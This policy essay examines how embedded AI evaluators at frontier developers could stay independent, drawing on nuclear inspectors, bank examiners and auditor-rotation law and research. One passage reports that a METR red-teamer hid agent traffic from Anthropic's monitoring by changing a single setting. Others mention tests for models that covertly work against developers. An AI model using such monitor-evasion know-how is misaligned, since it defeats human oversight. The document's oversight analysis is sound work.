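The ban on retaliation addresses the financial side of the *intimidation threat* well. It gives less protection to an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee and mainly fears losing access. A broad reading of "retaliation" would include offering an evaluator a smaller role next time, but the letter's examples are lawsuits and funding.

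Openness helps here too, since a developer will find it harder to silence an evaluator who can go to the board and then to the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The letter's condition could allow this if the delay were short and had a fixed end. Openness does little to reduce the *advocacy threat*, because an evaluator could publish everything and still argue the company's case.

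Privileged access helps evaluators find problems, but it also worsens the *familiarity threat*. Private conversations with staff are valuable because managers can't supervise them, but they can also lead to friendships between evaluators and staff. Embedding evaluators from several organisations may help if they don't all befriend the same people.

None of the five conditions limits how long an evaluator may stay, so a developer could meet all five and keep the same evaluator for fifteen years. The signatories say their list is not comprehensive, so they may have been more concerned with getting evaluators into companies at all. The omission matters more at Anthropic, where METR's stay has no announced end, than at OpenAI, where Apollo's is short.

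### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each operating site normally has at least two. They attend the plant's meetings, walk through the control room, watch maintenance and read the plant's list of faults. They choose much of what they look at each day, so managers can't prepare everything in advance.

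These inspectors are federal employees who report to managers in an NRC regional office. The managers visit the plants partly to check that the inspectors are still objective. The plant's owner has no say over the inspectors' pay or promotion. The owner pays fees for inspections, but the NRC sets them by rule and the owner can't withhold them after a bad report. Inspectors are also not allowed to own shares in the companies they regulate.

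NRC rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access to a plant as its regular employees, which is similar to what Altman promised evaluators. The plant's owner must provide free office space, and the owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. An equivalent rule for AI developers would bar managers from telling a team which records an evaluator was about to open.

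The NRC has long limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years. It raised the limit from five years after a review, giving more weight to continuity. Inspectors need a long time to learn a reactor's equipment, much of which stays in place for decades. AI models change much faster. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, an evaluator who stayed seven years would see about 23 releases. Technical knowledge of the first model would be of little use by the end, although knowledge of the company's people and habits would last longer. A seven-year limit would therefore be hard to justify for AI on the same grounds.

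Resident inspectors don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors while the damage grew. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to reduce the cost to its owner, which the NRC's chairman disputed. If the inspector general was right, the leniency came from the inspectors' own agency, and moving inspectors between plants wouldn't have prevented it.

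### Examiners at large banks

American bank regulators also station staff at the largest banks. The main regulators are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, whose New York branch oversees many of the biggest banking groups. Examiners have the legal power to demand a bank's records, and the bank can't remove them.

Both regulators normally move the lead examiner to another bank after about five years. Under a 2004 law, senior examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they recently oversaw. An examiner who breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry of up to five years, or both. Congress passed the law after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more of its senior supervisory staff.

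These protections didn't stop examiners from becoming too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to examine its supervision. Beim's 2009 report concluded that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in finding and following up problems. Staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told Beim's team that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture, meaning that supervisors had come to share the banks' point of view.

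The report relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when people tend to remember warnings that nobody acted on. It didn't measure how many examiners were captured or how quickly. But if capture typically takes about three weeks, rotation alone can't do much, because even an examiner who moved every year would spend the other 49 weeks captured. Beim's findings suggest that examiners also need superiors who want to hear bad news and will support them when the bank complains.

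Clubic reports that Anthropic has compared its scheme to resident bank examiners while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is legal power. A bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, and the NRC can shut down a reactor, but METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed. If examiners with secure public jobs and legal powers became deferential, evaluators who need the company's invitation could be at least as vulnerable.

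Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank usually stay secret. METR can publish its findings, and its reputation would suffer if an incident revealed something it should have reported, so it has a reason to be candid that examiners mostly lack. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, has argued that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

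Developers could adopt several of the older safeguards without a new law. An embedded evaluator could report to a manager who works elsewhere and has clearance to read the team's work. The contract could guarantee access without advance warning, set an end date, and bar evaluators from taking a job at the developer for a year. The hiring restriction could matter a lot because frontier developers hire from the same small group of specialists and can pay far more than a non-profit.

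### One resident team or several

OpenAI has chosen four organisations, while METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic. The open letter's signatories prefer having several organisations. Several cost more than one, though probably not enough to matter to a frontier developer. If each team member costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), a team of six costs $3 million and four teams cost $12 million. Qualified people are harder to find than the money. Four teams would also take up more of the engineers' time, especially if they all asked the same questions.

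Each extra organisation with access to a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken. If each organisation had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among four would be about 8%. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping evidence on their own computers, and OpenAI includes a secure on-site environment in its protocols. Developers can also show each team only what it needs, but then no team sees the whole company.

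Comparing several teams' findings might reveal capture, since a captured team would publish milder findings than the others, but detecting capture this way is harder than it sounds. Suppose two teams examine the same model, and each independently finds 60% of its serious problems. An honest team reports everything it finds, while a captured team reports only half of what it finds.

| Teams | Problems that only one team reports | Problems that at least one team reports |
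|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 48% | 84% |
| One honest, one captured | 54% | 72% |
| Both captured | 42% | 51% |

Two honest teams disagree about nearly half of the problems because each misses some of them. Disagreement rises only slightly when one team is captured. In the worst case, when both are captured, the teams agree more often than two honest teams would, so agreement is not a reliable sign of independence.

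A better clue is which team misses more problems. In the mixed case, 42% of the problems appear only in the honest team's report and 12% only in the captured team's. That imbalance should prompt questions, although an honest but less skilled team would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check whether the team that reported fewer problems had found the missing ones and left them out.

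The last column gives a stronger reason to have several teams. If one team has been captured, adding an honest second team raises the share of problems that somebody reports from 30% to 72%. This works even if nobody discovers which team was captured, but only if the teams look at the same things.

Evaluators who work inside a company can still fail to follow up on risks they identify. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, although both the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the New York Fed had teams of examiners at the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later reported that the New York Fed had recognised risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did, and hadn't discussed those risks with the OCC.

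OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different jobs, so readers will have few chances to compare their findings. The main overlap is between Apollo, which is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR, which is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. If OpenAI gave both teams the same sample of records from that run, and neither saw the other's conclusions until both had finished, readers could compare their judgements.

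## How tenure limits, rotation and cooling-off periods work

A developer can add a second team of evaluators in case the first has become too friendly with the developer's staff. It can also replace the first team on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But departing auditors take knowledge with them, and their successors need time to rebuild it.

### Four kinds of rule

A tenure limit caps how long an auditor may serve one auditee without a break. It can apply to an audit organisation, its staff, or both.

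*Firm rotation* replaces the whole auditing organisation. It deals most directly with the familiarity threat, since the new team has no personal ties to the company's staff. It also reduces the self-review threat, because the new organisation has no earlier reports to defend. The self-interest threat shrinks towards the end of a term, when the auditor has less future income from the client to lose. But an auditor in its final year may hope for a consulting contract instead, so firm rotation works better alongside a ban on selling other services to a recent client.

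*Staff rotation* replaces the lead auditor or the team but keeps the same audit organisation, much as nuclear regulators move inspectors between plants. It breaks up friendships between auditors and the client's staff while keeping the files and tools in place. The self-interest threat remains because the organisation still wants to keep the client. The new lead may also hesitate to contradict a predecessor who is now a colleague or boss.

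*Compulsory re-tendering* requires the company to invite competing bids for its audit after a set number of years. If the current auditor bids and wins, the tender does little to reduce familiarity. It can also worsen the self-interest threat, because an upcoming tender gives the auditor a new reason to please whoever will pick the winner. Re-tendering is therefore much more useful if the managers under audit don't run it.

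A *cooling-off period* is a required wait before an auditor can return to a former client, or before a person can move between auditor and auditee. The first kind stops two firms from handing the same client back and forth every year. Making an individual auditor wait before joining a client weakens the self-interest threat that comes from hoping for a job there. Making a developer's former employee wait before auditing the developer mainly addresses self-review, since a former engineer might otherwise audit her own work.

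None of these rules does much about the advocacy or intimidation threats. A company can bully a new auditor in its first week.

### The limits in existing law

American law limits how long an individual may audit a company but not how long a firm may. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the accounting industry lobbied heavily, and the new rules required only staff and partners (the senior accountants who lead a firm's audits) to rotate. Congress ordered a study of mandatory firm rotation, which the U.S. Code defines as a limit on the years one firm may audit one company.

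Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which sets out the steps for reporting illegal acts, also limits how long partners can work on a company's audit. Under the U.S. Code, a firm may not audit a company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on that audit in each of the previous five years. By itself, this wording would let a partner skip one year and return for five more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) prevents this by making lead partners stay off the audit for five years. The rules that the SEC (2003) wrote to implement the law also cover some less senior partners.

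The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 limits how long individual auditors and audit firms may audit "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Its Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, limits how long an organisation may carry them out. The international ethics code for accountants also limits how long individuals may serve, to seven years according to aCOWtancy's *AAA syllabus*, a study aid for accountancy students.

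| Rule | Whom it covers | Longest stay | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| US securities law | Certain other partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| US securities law | Auditors who become a client's chief executive or finance chief | No limit | 1 year, or their old firm can't do the audit |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | The whole firm | 10 years; up to 20 or 24 where a country allows it, plus 2 in exceptional cases | 4 years |
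| EU Regulation 537/2014 | Key partners | 7 years, or less if a country chooses | 3 years |
| International ethics code | Lead partner | 7 years, plus 1 in unforeseen circumstances such as illness | Depends on role |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The whole audit organisation | 10 years in a row | None before returning; no related consulting for 12 months before and after an audit |

The EU limits an auditor's tenure at a company to ten years, but extensions can bring the total to 26. A country may let a company keep its auditor for 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first ten run out, or for 24 if at that point it appoints two or more firms to audit it jointly. A regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases.

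Countries have used these options very differently. In 2017, Bulgaria limited tenure to seven years, Italy and Portugal to nine, and Ireland and the Netherlands to ten with no extension, according to Mazars' *Europe's new experiment* (2017). Most EU countries allowed 20 years with a tender. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 13 different regimes across 30 European countries. Similar variation would be a serious nuisance in AI, where a few auditors would have to serve developers that operate worldwide.

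According to CEAOB (2021), the committee of EU audit regulators, a company that chose its auditor through a tender can renew the appointment within the first ten years without holding another. For each tender, the company's audit committee must recommend at least two candidates and justify its preference. The company also may not exclude firms that earned less than 15% of the country's audit fees from public-interest entities in the previous year. A similar rule would be useful in AI, because a new auditor will struggle to win work from developers that already know METR and Apollo.

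The EU rules also make it hard for an audit firm to reset its tenure. CEAOB says that earlier years still count after a break shorter than four years, so a firm that audits a company for eight years and returns after two years away has only two years left under a ten-year limit. Time served by firms that the auditor has bought or merged with counts too. A small AI evaluator could evade such a limit if its team resigned and founded a new organisation. A limit on individuals would still apply to the team's members, which is a good reason to limit both firms and individuals.

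Article 37 of the Digital Services Act doesn't limit how long an individual can lead a platform's audits, so one person could lead them for the full ten years allowed to an organisation. It also sets no minimum gap before an organisation can return. The Act dates from 2022, so no organisation has reached the limit yet, and nobody knows whether a one-year break would be enough to restart the ten years.

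The Center for Audit Quality reports that the US SEC may revisit its independence rules, though a proposal wouldn't come before 2027.

### Tenure in AI proposals

Outside legislation, the main proposals for AI audits mention rotation or cooling-off periods but do not specify a number of years. The independence section of *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. Like the open letter on embedded evaluators, it sets no tenure limit. *Outsider Oversight* would let an oversight board decide whether to require rotation.

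In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews to reduce the risk of capture. They acknowledge that rotation reduces continuity and requires enough evaluators. But they also recommend continuous assessments, which have no successive reviews, so someone would have to choose when evaluators rotate.

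Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that non-embedded staff from the evaluators' organisation review the findings periodically. This is sensible, but at Anthropic it would first require relaxing the rule that stops the embedded team from sharing its work with the rest of METR.

American law exempts accounting firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners from rotating their partners, provided the national audit regulator reviews each affected audit at least every three years. AI evaluators are small enough to need a similar exemption, but the United States has no equivalent regulator to review their work.

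### How long a term should last

The best term length depends on how quickly auditors learn and how quickly they become lenient. The figures in this table are invented. As before, the quality of an audit is the chance of finding a serious problem multiplied by the chance of reporting it.

| Year of service | Chance of finding | Chance of reporting | Quality that year | Average quality so far | Average with a good handover |
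|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The best term is five years, because it gives the highest average quality of work over the whole cycle. The auditor does its best work in year three, but replacing it then would mean a weak first year every three years. Keeping the auditor for another year raises the average as long as that year's work is better than the average so far. The fifth year raises it (0.62 against 0.60), but a sixth would lower it (0.56 against 0.61).

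The last column assumes that a good handover lets a new auditor start with a 0.65 chance of finding a problem and stay one year ahead on that measure. The average then peaks at four years, narrowly ahead of three (0.674 against 0.672). Handover raises the average for every term length in the table. It also shortens the best term, because each change of auditor reduces the chance of finding a problem by less.

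Without a good handover, terms of three to six years give nearly the same average, while changing auditors every year is much worse. Very long terms are harder to judge. A ten-year term would average 0.58 if the chance of reporting stopped falling after year six, but 0.52 if it kept falling by eight points a year.

Real curves could be much flatter than the invented one. Professors who studied 2,385 changes of lead partner at American companies found that audit quality was mostly unrelated to how long a partner had served within the five-year limit, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

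Evidence on how quickly evaluators learn an AI developer's systems is only anecdotal. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the system covered only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it. METR said some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That knowledge evidently helped, but the employee learned enough in three weeks to find them, so an embedded evaluator may need far less than the three years in the example to become good at the job.

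Fast model change could shorten the best term further by making auditors' knowledge out of date. Suppose this happened so quickly that an auditor's chance of finding a problem never rose above 0.65. Without a good handover, the best term would fall from five years to three, with an average of 0.55. If a handover gave each new auditor the full 0.65 chance on the first day, longer service would make them more lenient but no more skilled, so the best term would be one year, with an average of 0.62.

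Some knowledge lasts longer than that. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and training runs as they happen, and monitoring a model's live behaviour continuously, because these things change at different speeds. A team could therefore rotate its model testers every year or two and keep its governance specialists longer. But governance specialists spend their days with managers, so they are probably the most likely to become too trusting.

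Fast change also makes a new auditor's weak first year matter more, since the developer may release about three major models while the auditor is still learning.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Rotation works only if another auditor is available to take over. Suppose there are six developers and three auditors, each able to lead two audits at a time. Terms last three years, and an auditor must then wait three years before returning to the same developer.

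| Years | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 3 and 4 | Developers 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | B | C |
| 4–6 | B | C | A |
| 7–9 | C | A | B |
| 10–12 | A | B | C |

This can continue indefinitely. Each auditor returns to a developer after six years away, twice the required gap.

Now suppose that Developer 1's models could help someone make a biological weapon, so its lead auditor must be competent in biosecurity, and only A and B are. The two can still alternate, since each would be away for exactly three years. But B has sold Developer 1 consulting, and a conflict-of-interest rule bars B from auditing it. When A's three years run out, nobody can take over. Developer 1 cannot rotate, although there are still three auditors and six places for six developers. (If all six developers needed a biosecurity specialist in the lead, the shortage would be worse, because A and B can lead only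 four audits between them.)

A regulator could extend A's term, as EU regulators can. That solves the problem for a year or two but keeps the familiar auditor in place. Developer 1 could also plan ahead by ending B's consulting contract two years into A's term. Under a rule like the Digital Services Act's, B would become eligible after 12 months without related consulting. Even then, B might have to audit a safeguard it had helped to design.

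The more promising solution is for C to lead the audit and bring in an outside biosecurity specialist. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting when an organisation lacks expertise, with the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. This would work only if the specialist didn't come from A or B, so there is good reason to pay for training new specialists before a tenure limit takes effect.

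Rotation also exposes more auditors to each developer's confidential information. By year nine, each auditor in the table has worked inside all six developers. Some concern about this is reasonable, since an auditor could remember a rival's training methods even if she took no documents. Developers might respond by giving each new auditor less access, which would lower the chance of finding problems and could cancel out the benefit of a new auditor's perspective.

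### Handing over to a new auditor

A good handover starts before the old auditor leaves. If the old and new auditors overlap for six months, the new one can attend interviews, watch tests and ask why the old team stopped pursuing a particular suspicion. In the staffing example, six developers on three-year terms would have two changes of auditor a year between them. If the changes were spread evenly, one overlap would always be under way, and the three auditors together would need capacity for seven audits instead of six. If every developer changed auditor on the same day, the auditors would need capacity for twelve.

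The departing auditor should also pass on its working papers, which record the evidence it gathered, the tests it ran and the reasons for its conclusions. EU law requires it to give its successor access to its additional reports from previous years and to information it sent to regulators, and to be able to prove that it did so. An AI auditor's file should include tests that didn't work and suspicions it couldn't confirm, because its successor could otherwise spend months repeating the same work.

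The file should also state what each conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to specify its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. Suppose the previous auditor concluded in March that a developer's monitoring covered every internal agent, assuming that all agents ran on one computer cluster. A successor who reads that assumption can check it right away. If the developer opened a second cluster in May, the conclusion no longer holds.

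American accounting firms must keep working papers for at least seven years under the U.S. Code, and EU firms must keep theirs for at least five. Five years would be too short for the rota above, because auditor A could have destroyed its working papers from its first term by the time it returned to Developer 1 in year ten.

It also matters who holds the auditor's notes. Embedded evaluators may work on the developer's computers, and developers have good security reasons to restrict copies. But if the developer holds the only copy, it controls what the next auditor inherits. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment's independence, and they mention escrow, in which a third party keeps the notes, as one possible rule. The auditor could also keep the notes on the developer's premises in encrypted storage that the developer couldn't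 read or delete.

Replacing staff gradually preserves knowledge that nobody wrote down. EU law requires accounting firms to rotate their senior audit staff in phases, person by person. An AI evaluator with six people at a developer could replace two each year, so that each served three years and four of the six always had experience of the company. The newcomers would learn from their colleagues where the records are, but they would also learn which managers the team trusts and which problems it has stopped worrying about, and so could become lenient themselves.

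A complete change of organisation has a milder form of this problem, because the new auditor may accept its predecessor's judgements along with the evidence. If the handover in the invented example made the new auditor a year more lenient as well as a year more skilled, average quality would peak at 0.65 after three years, still better than the 0.61 without a handover. An easy precaution would be to let the new auditor examine the raw evidence in a few important areas before reading its predecessor's conclusions.

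### People who change sides

American law tries to stop auditors from going easy on a company that might hire them. An accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began, though the rule doesn't penalize the person who moved.

A cooling-off rule that disqualifies the whole audit firm when a client hires one of its auditors could backfire if copied for AI. A developer that disliked a tough evaluator could disqualify the evaluator's whole organisation by hiring the team's leader as its head of safety. A large listed company that tried this would still be audited by another big accounting firm, but there might be no other evaluator with the right skills to assess an AI developer. It would be better to bar the individual from taking the job for a year and let the organisation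 continue its evaluation.

The bar should also cover more jobs than the American rule, which applies to people who oversee a company's financial reporting. At an AI developer, even a junior evaluator could hope for a well-paid research post.

Cooling-off periods start when someone leaves, but the temptation to please the company begins earlier, when a recruiter calls. Under SEC rules, the largest accounting firms are expected to make staff promptly report job talks with a client. The firm must then take the person off that client's audit immediately and review their work on it. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice now at very little cost.

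In the other direction, the American rule bars a client's former employee who joins its accounting firm from taking part in, or influencing, the audit of any period in which he or she worked for the client. AI systems don't divide neatly into years as accounts do. Under such a rule, an engineer who designed a monitoring system in 2026 and left that December could audit the developer's work in 2027, and might examine her own system. An AI rule should bar people from auditing anything they helped to build for as long as the developer uses it.

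Brundage and colleagues worry that long cooling-off periods would exclude too many of the few people who understand frontier models. They propose letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, but not as lead auditors, if the auditor justifies the exception and discloses it prominently. For example, a former engineer could test whether AI agents can escape from a closed test environment, while someone who has never worked for the developer chooses the tests and writes the conclusions.

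A lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. One proposal is that leads sign their findings. Signing would give them a reason to be careful, but it would not give them the knowledge to check the subcontractor's work. A second specialist with no ties to the developer could repeat a sample of the tests.

The people who supervise auditors need cooling-off periods too. In the EU, someone who leaves an accounting firm must wait three years before inspecting that firm for a regulator. If AI auditors get a regulator, it will probably recruit from the few organisations it supervises, and a three-year wait could leave it very short of inspectors.

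Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might also have to wait before joining a competitor of the developer they assessed. This would protect trade secrets, but it would bar departing evaluators from most of the frontier industry during the wait. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that cooling-off periods could make recruitment harder. Paying people during the wait would help with this. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000, an evaluator that lost two people a year to developers would need another $600,000 a year in its budget.

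## What studies of auditor rotation have found

Accounting researchers have tried for decades to measure how fast auditors learn and how fast they become lenient. Much of their work compares companies that have kept one auditor for years with companies that recently changed auditors, and that comparison can easily mislead.

### Why long and short tenures are hard to compare

Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy published one of the best-known studies of tenure and fraud in 2004. They compared American companies that the SEC had cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies it hadn't cited. They found that fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a company, and found no evidence that it was more likely when the auditor had served for a long time.

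New auditors may miss fraud because they don't yet know the company. But fraud can also cause short tenures, because a company that is falsifying its accounts has a reason to replace an auditor who asks awkward questions, and a cautious auditor has a reason to resign. A law that made honest companies change auditors therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to more fraud.

The same doubt applies to findings that favor long tenure. Smith's *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* cites a 2014 review by Mark DeFond and Jieying Zhang, who concluded that most studies link longer tenure to better audits, but this may be because well-run companies have less reason to change auditors.

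*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found that in the year before a company changed audit firms, its auditor was 6.8 percentage points more likely to report a serious weakness in the company's financial controls. Across the whole sample, auditors reported such weaknesses in only 2.9% of cases. A researcher who compared new auditors with old ones would therefore be comparing troubled companies with healthy ones.

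A compulsory limit helps researchers because it fixes the date of the change in advance. If a partner must leave after five years, she leaves whether or not the client is honest. Researchers can then compare each company before and after the change. They can also compare a country's companies before and after a new rule, although anything else that changed in those years could affect the result.

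About 38% of the partner changes that Gipper and colleagues studied came before the mandatory five-year limit. Where they could see no ordinary reason for an early change, such as retirement or promotion, regulators were about 14 percentage points more likely to have found severe faults in the departing partner's last audit. Audit firms seem to replace some partners early for poor work, so researchers need to separate early changes from compulsory ones.

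### Three effects of changing the auditor

Rotation can change the quality of an audit in at least three ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

A new auditor may take a *fresh look*. She hasn't approved last year's methods and has no friends at the company, so she may question something her predecessor had stopped noticing. The effect should be visible after the change of auditor, especially in the discovery of old mistakes.

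An outgoing auditor may take more care because a successor will check the work, which should improve the audits just before a change. This effect could look much like that of having no future fees to protect, which also makes an auditor bolder near the end of a term.

The third effect is the new auditor's *ignorance*. She doesn't know the company's systems yet and may miss a problem that her predecessor would have caught, so audits should be worse in the first year or two.

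A new auditor brings a fresh look but knows less about the company, so a study of the first year measures only the net effect of the two. Suppose the outgoing auditor finds 70% of the serious problems and reports 80% of those, while the new one finds 60% and reports 93% of those. Each reports about 56% of the serious problems. A researcher would see no change in quality, although the new auditor is less skilled at finding problems and more candid about reporting them.

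Researchers also rarely observe audit quality directly, so they often rely on *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that isn't cash. If a company reports a profit of $100 million but its operations brought in only $80 million in cash, its accruals are $20 million. If a statistical model based on similar companies predicts accruals of $15 million, the unexplained part is $5 million. Managers can inflate profits through accruals, for example by being optimistic about which customers will pay. A large unexplained amount is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong or that the auditor did a bad job.

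### Changing the lead partner

The most encouraging evidence for staff rotation comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used records of audit adjustments at Chinese listed companies in the late 2000s. An adjustment is a correction that the auditor requires a company to make to its draft accounts before publishing them. Adjustments measure audit quality more directly than accruals do, because they record something the auditor noticed and insisted on changing.

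Lennox and colleagues found that audit adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. The first-year rise may reflect the new partner's fresh look at the accounts. A fresh look can't explain the earlier rise, because the old partner was still in charge. That partner may have been more careful because a successor would check the work, but also had less reason to please a client they were about to lose.

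Another Chinese study suggests that the benefit of rotation depends on the local legal system and audit market. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces where the legal system was less developed and no small group of firms dominated the audit market. Rotation brought no improvement where the legal system was stronger or a few large firms did most of the audits.

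A much larger American study by Gipper and colleagues found less of an effect, with audit quality mostly unrelated to a lead partner's years of service. The published version (2021) bases this finding on 2,385 compulsory changes of lead partner. The data came from confidential records of six large audit firms, provided by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. The records covered the years 2008 to 2014 and 3,333 companies, which together made up about 85% of the American stock market value in the study's main database.

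Gipper and colleagues based that conclusion on accruals and several other measures: accounts that companies later had to correct, warnings that a company might fail, reports of weak controls, a fraud-risk score, and faults that inspectors found. With so many measures and so large a sample, they could have detected even a small decline. For a company with $1 billion in assets, they could have detected a change in unexplained accruals as small as about $900,000 for each year the partner served.

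In Gipper and colleagues' first, simplest analysis, unexplained accruals fell slightly as partners served longer, which would suggest that audits improved with longer terms. The trend disappeared once they allowed for more differences between companies, such as how risky the auditor judged each company to be.

Companies did become more likely to announce corrections to earlier years' accounts soon after a new partner arrived. In one version of the analysis, the chance was 1.4 percentage points higher in a partner's first year than in the third, and the average was 6%. This is probably the clearest American evidence that new partners take a fresh look, because the mistakes were in accounts that the company had already published. But the new partners' own audits didn't improve. According to CPA Practice Advisor, misstatements were no less likely to occur in the first two years after a change.

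A second American team instead found hints that a new partner's unfamiliarity with a company may harm the audit. Huan Kuang, Huimin Li, Matthew Sherwood and Robert Whited searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 and found 171 changes of partner that companies had attributed to the five-year limit. CPA Practice Advisor reports that they found no decline in quality before a change and no improvement after it. Serious misstatements may even have been more common in the first year or so under a new partner, but the researchers urged caution because serious misstatements are rare and the sample is small.

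### Why American audits changed so little

The hours that auditors worked may explain this. Audits took 2.2% more hours in a new partner's first year than in the third, and fees were 1.4% lower. Audit firms seem to do extra work to make up for what a new partner doesn't know, and they seem to absorb the cost at first. Fees then rose slowly over the rest of the partner's term.

The outgoing lead partner also spent about 15% fewer hours on the audit in the fifth and final year than in the third. At large companies, however, the total hours of all the partners on the audit rose by about 4% in the fifth year. Gipper and colleagues think the incoming partner was "shadowing" the outgoing one, attending meetings and learning about the client before taking over. They saw no such rise at smaller companies, where the new partner had to put in more hours in the first year.

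Shadowing may reduce a new partner's fresh look at a company as well as their ignorance of it. Federsel (2024) points out in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* that shadowing, gradual changes of staff and an audit firm's standard methods could all stop a new partner from seeing a company differently. The American data fit this explanation but don't test it, because partners were not randomly assigned to shadow.

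The American result also doesn't cover terms of more than five years, because every lead partner in the study had to leave by then. Quality might fall in year eight or stay the same until year fifteen. Gipper and colleagues say their findings don't show that five years is the best limit or that compulsory rotation is justified.

Audit partners in China could return to an old client after a required two-year gap. Another Chinese study, *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* (Firth, Rui and Wu, 2012), found that a partner was more likely to return if the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Partners who came back also tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Some companies seem to have waited out a strict replacement and then got their old partner back. This is a good argument against letting two AI auditors alternate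 at the same developer after short breaks.

### Changing the whole firm

Firm rotation is harder to study because few countries have required it for long. Italy required it from 1975. Spain passed a limit in 1988 but repealed it in 1995, before any auditor could have reached it. South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms from 2006 to 2010.

| Country | Longest term | What researchers measured | Main result |
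|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 years, in three terms of 3 | Fees, hours and the quality of reported profits | Worse quality in the first three years |
| Spain | 9 years, never reached | Warnings that struggling companies might fail | No more warnings while the limit was law |
| South Korea | 6 years | Unexplained accruals, fees and hours | No significant change in quality; higher fees |

The Italian study has the most detail on costs. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms charged 16% less than normal in the first year, although they worked 17% more hours. They later raised their fees by more than the discount. DeAngelo's theory predicts this pattern. Cameran and colleagues also found that the quality of reported profits was lower in an auditor's first three years than later, and concluded that the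 Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation.

New auditors' unfamiliarity with the client could explain those poor early years, but so could Italy's renewal rules. An audit firm served a three-year term that could be renewed twice. It had to please the client to win each renewal, but in its third term it had no further renewal to seek. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014), which also studied Italy and was designed around these rules, found that auditors were more conservative in the last term, allowing companies less room to report optimistic profits.

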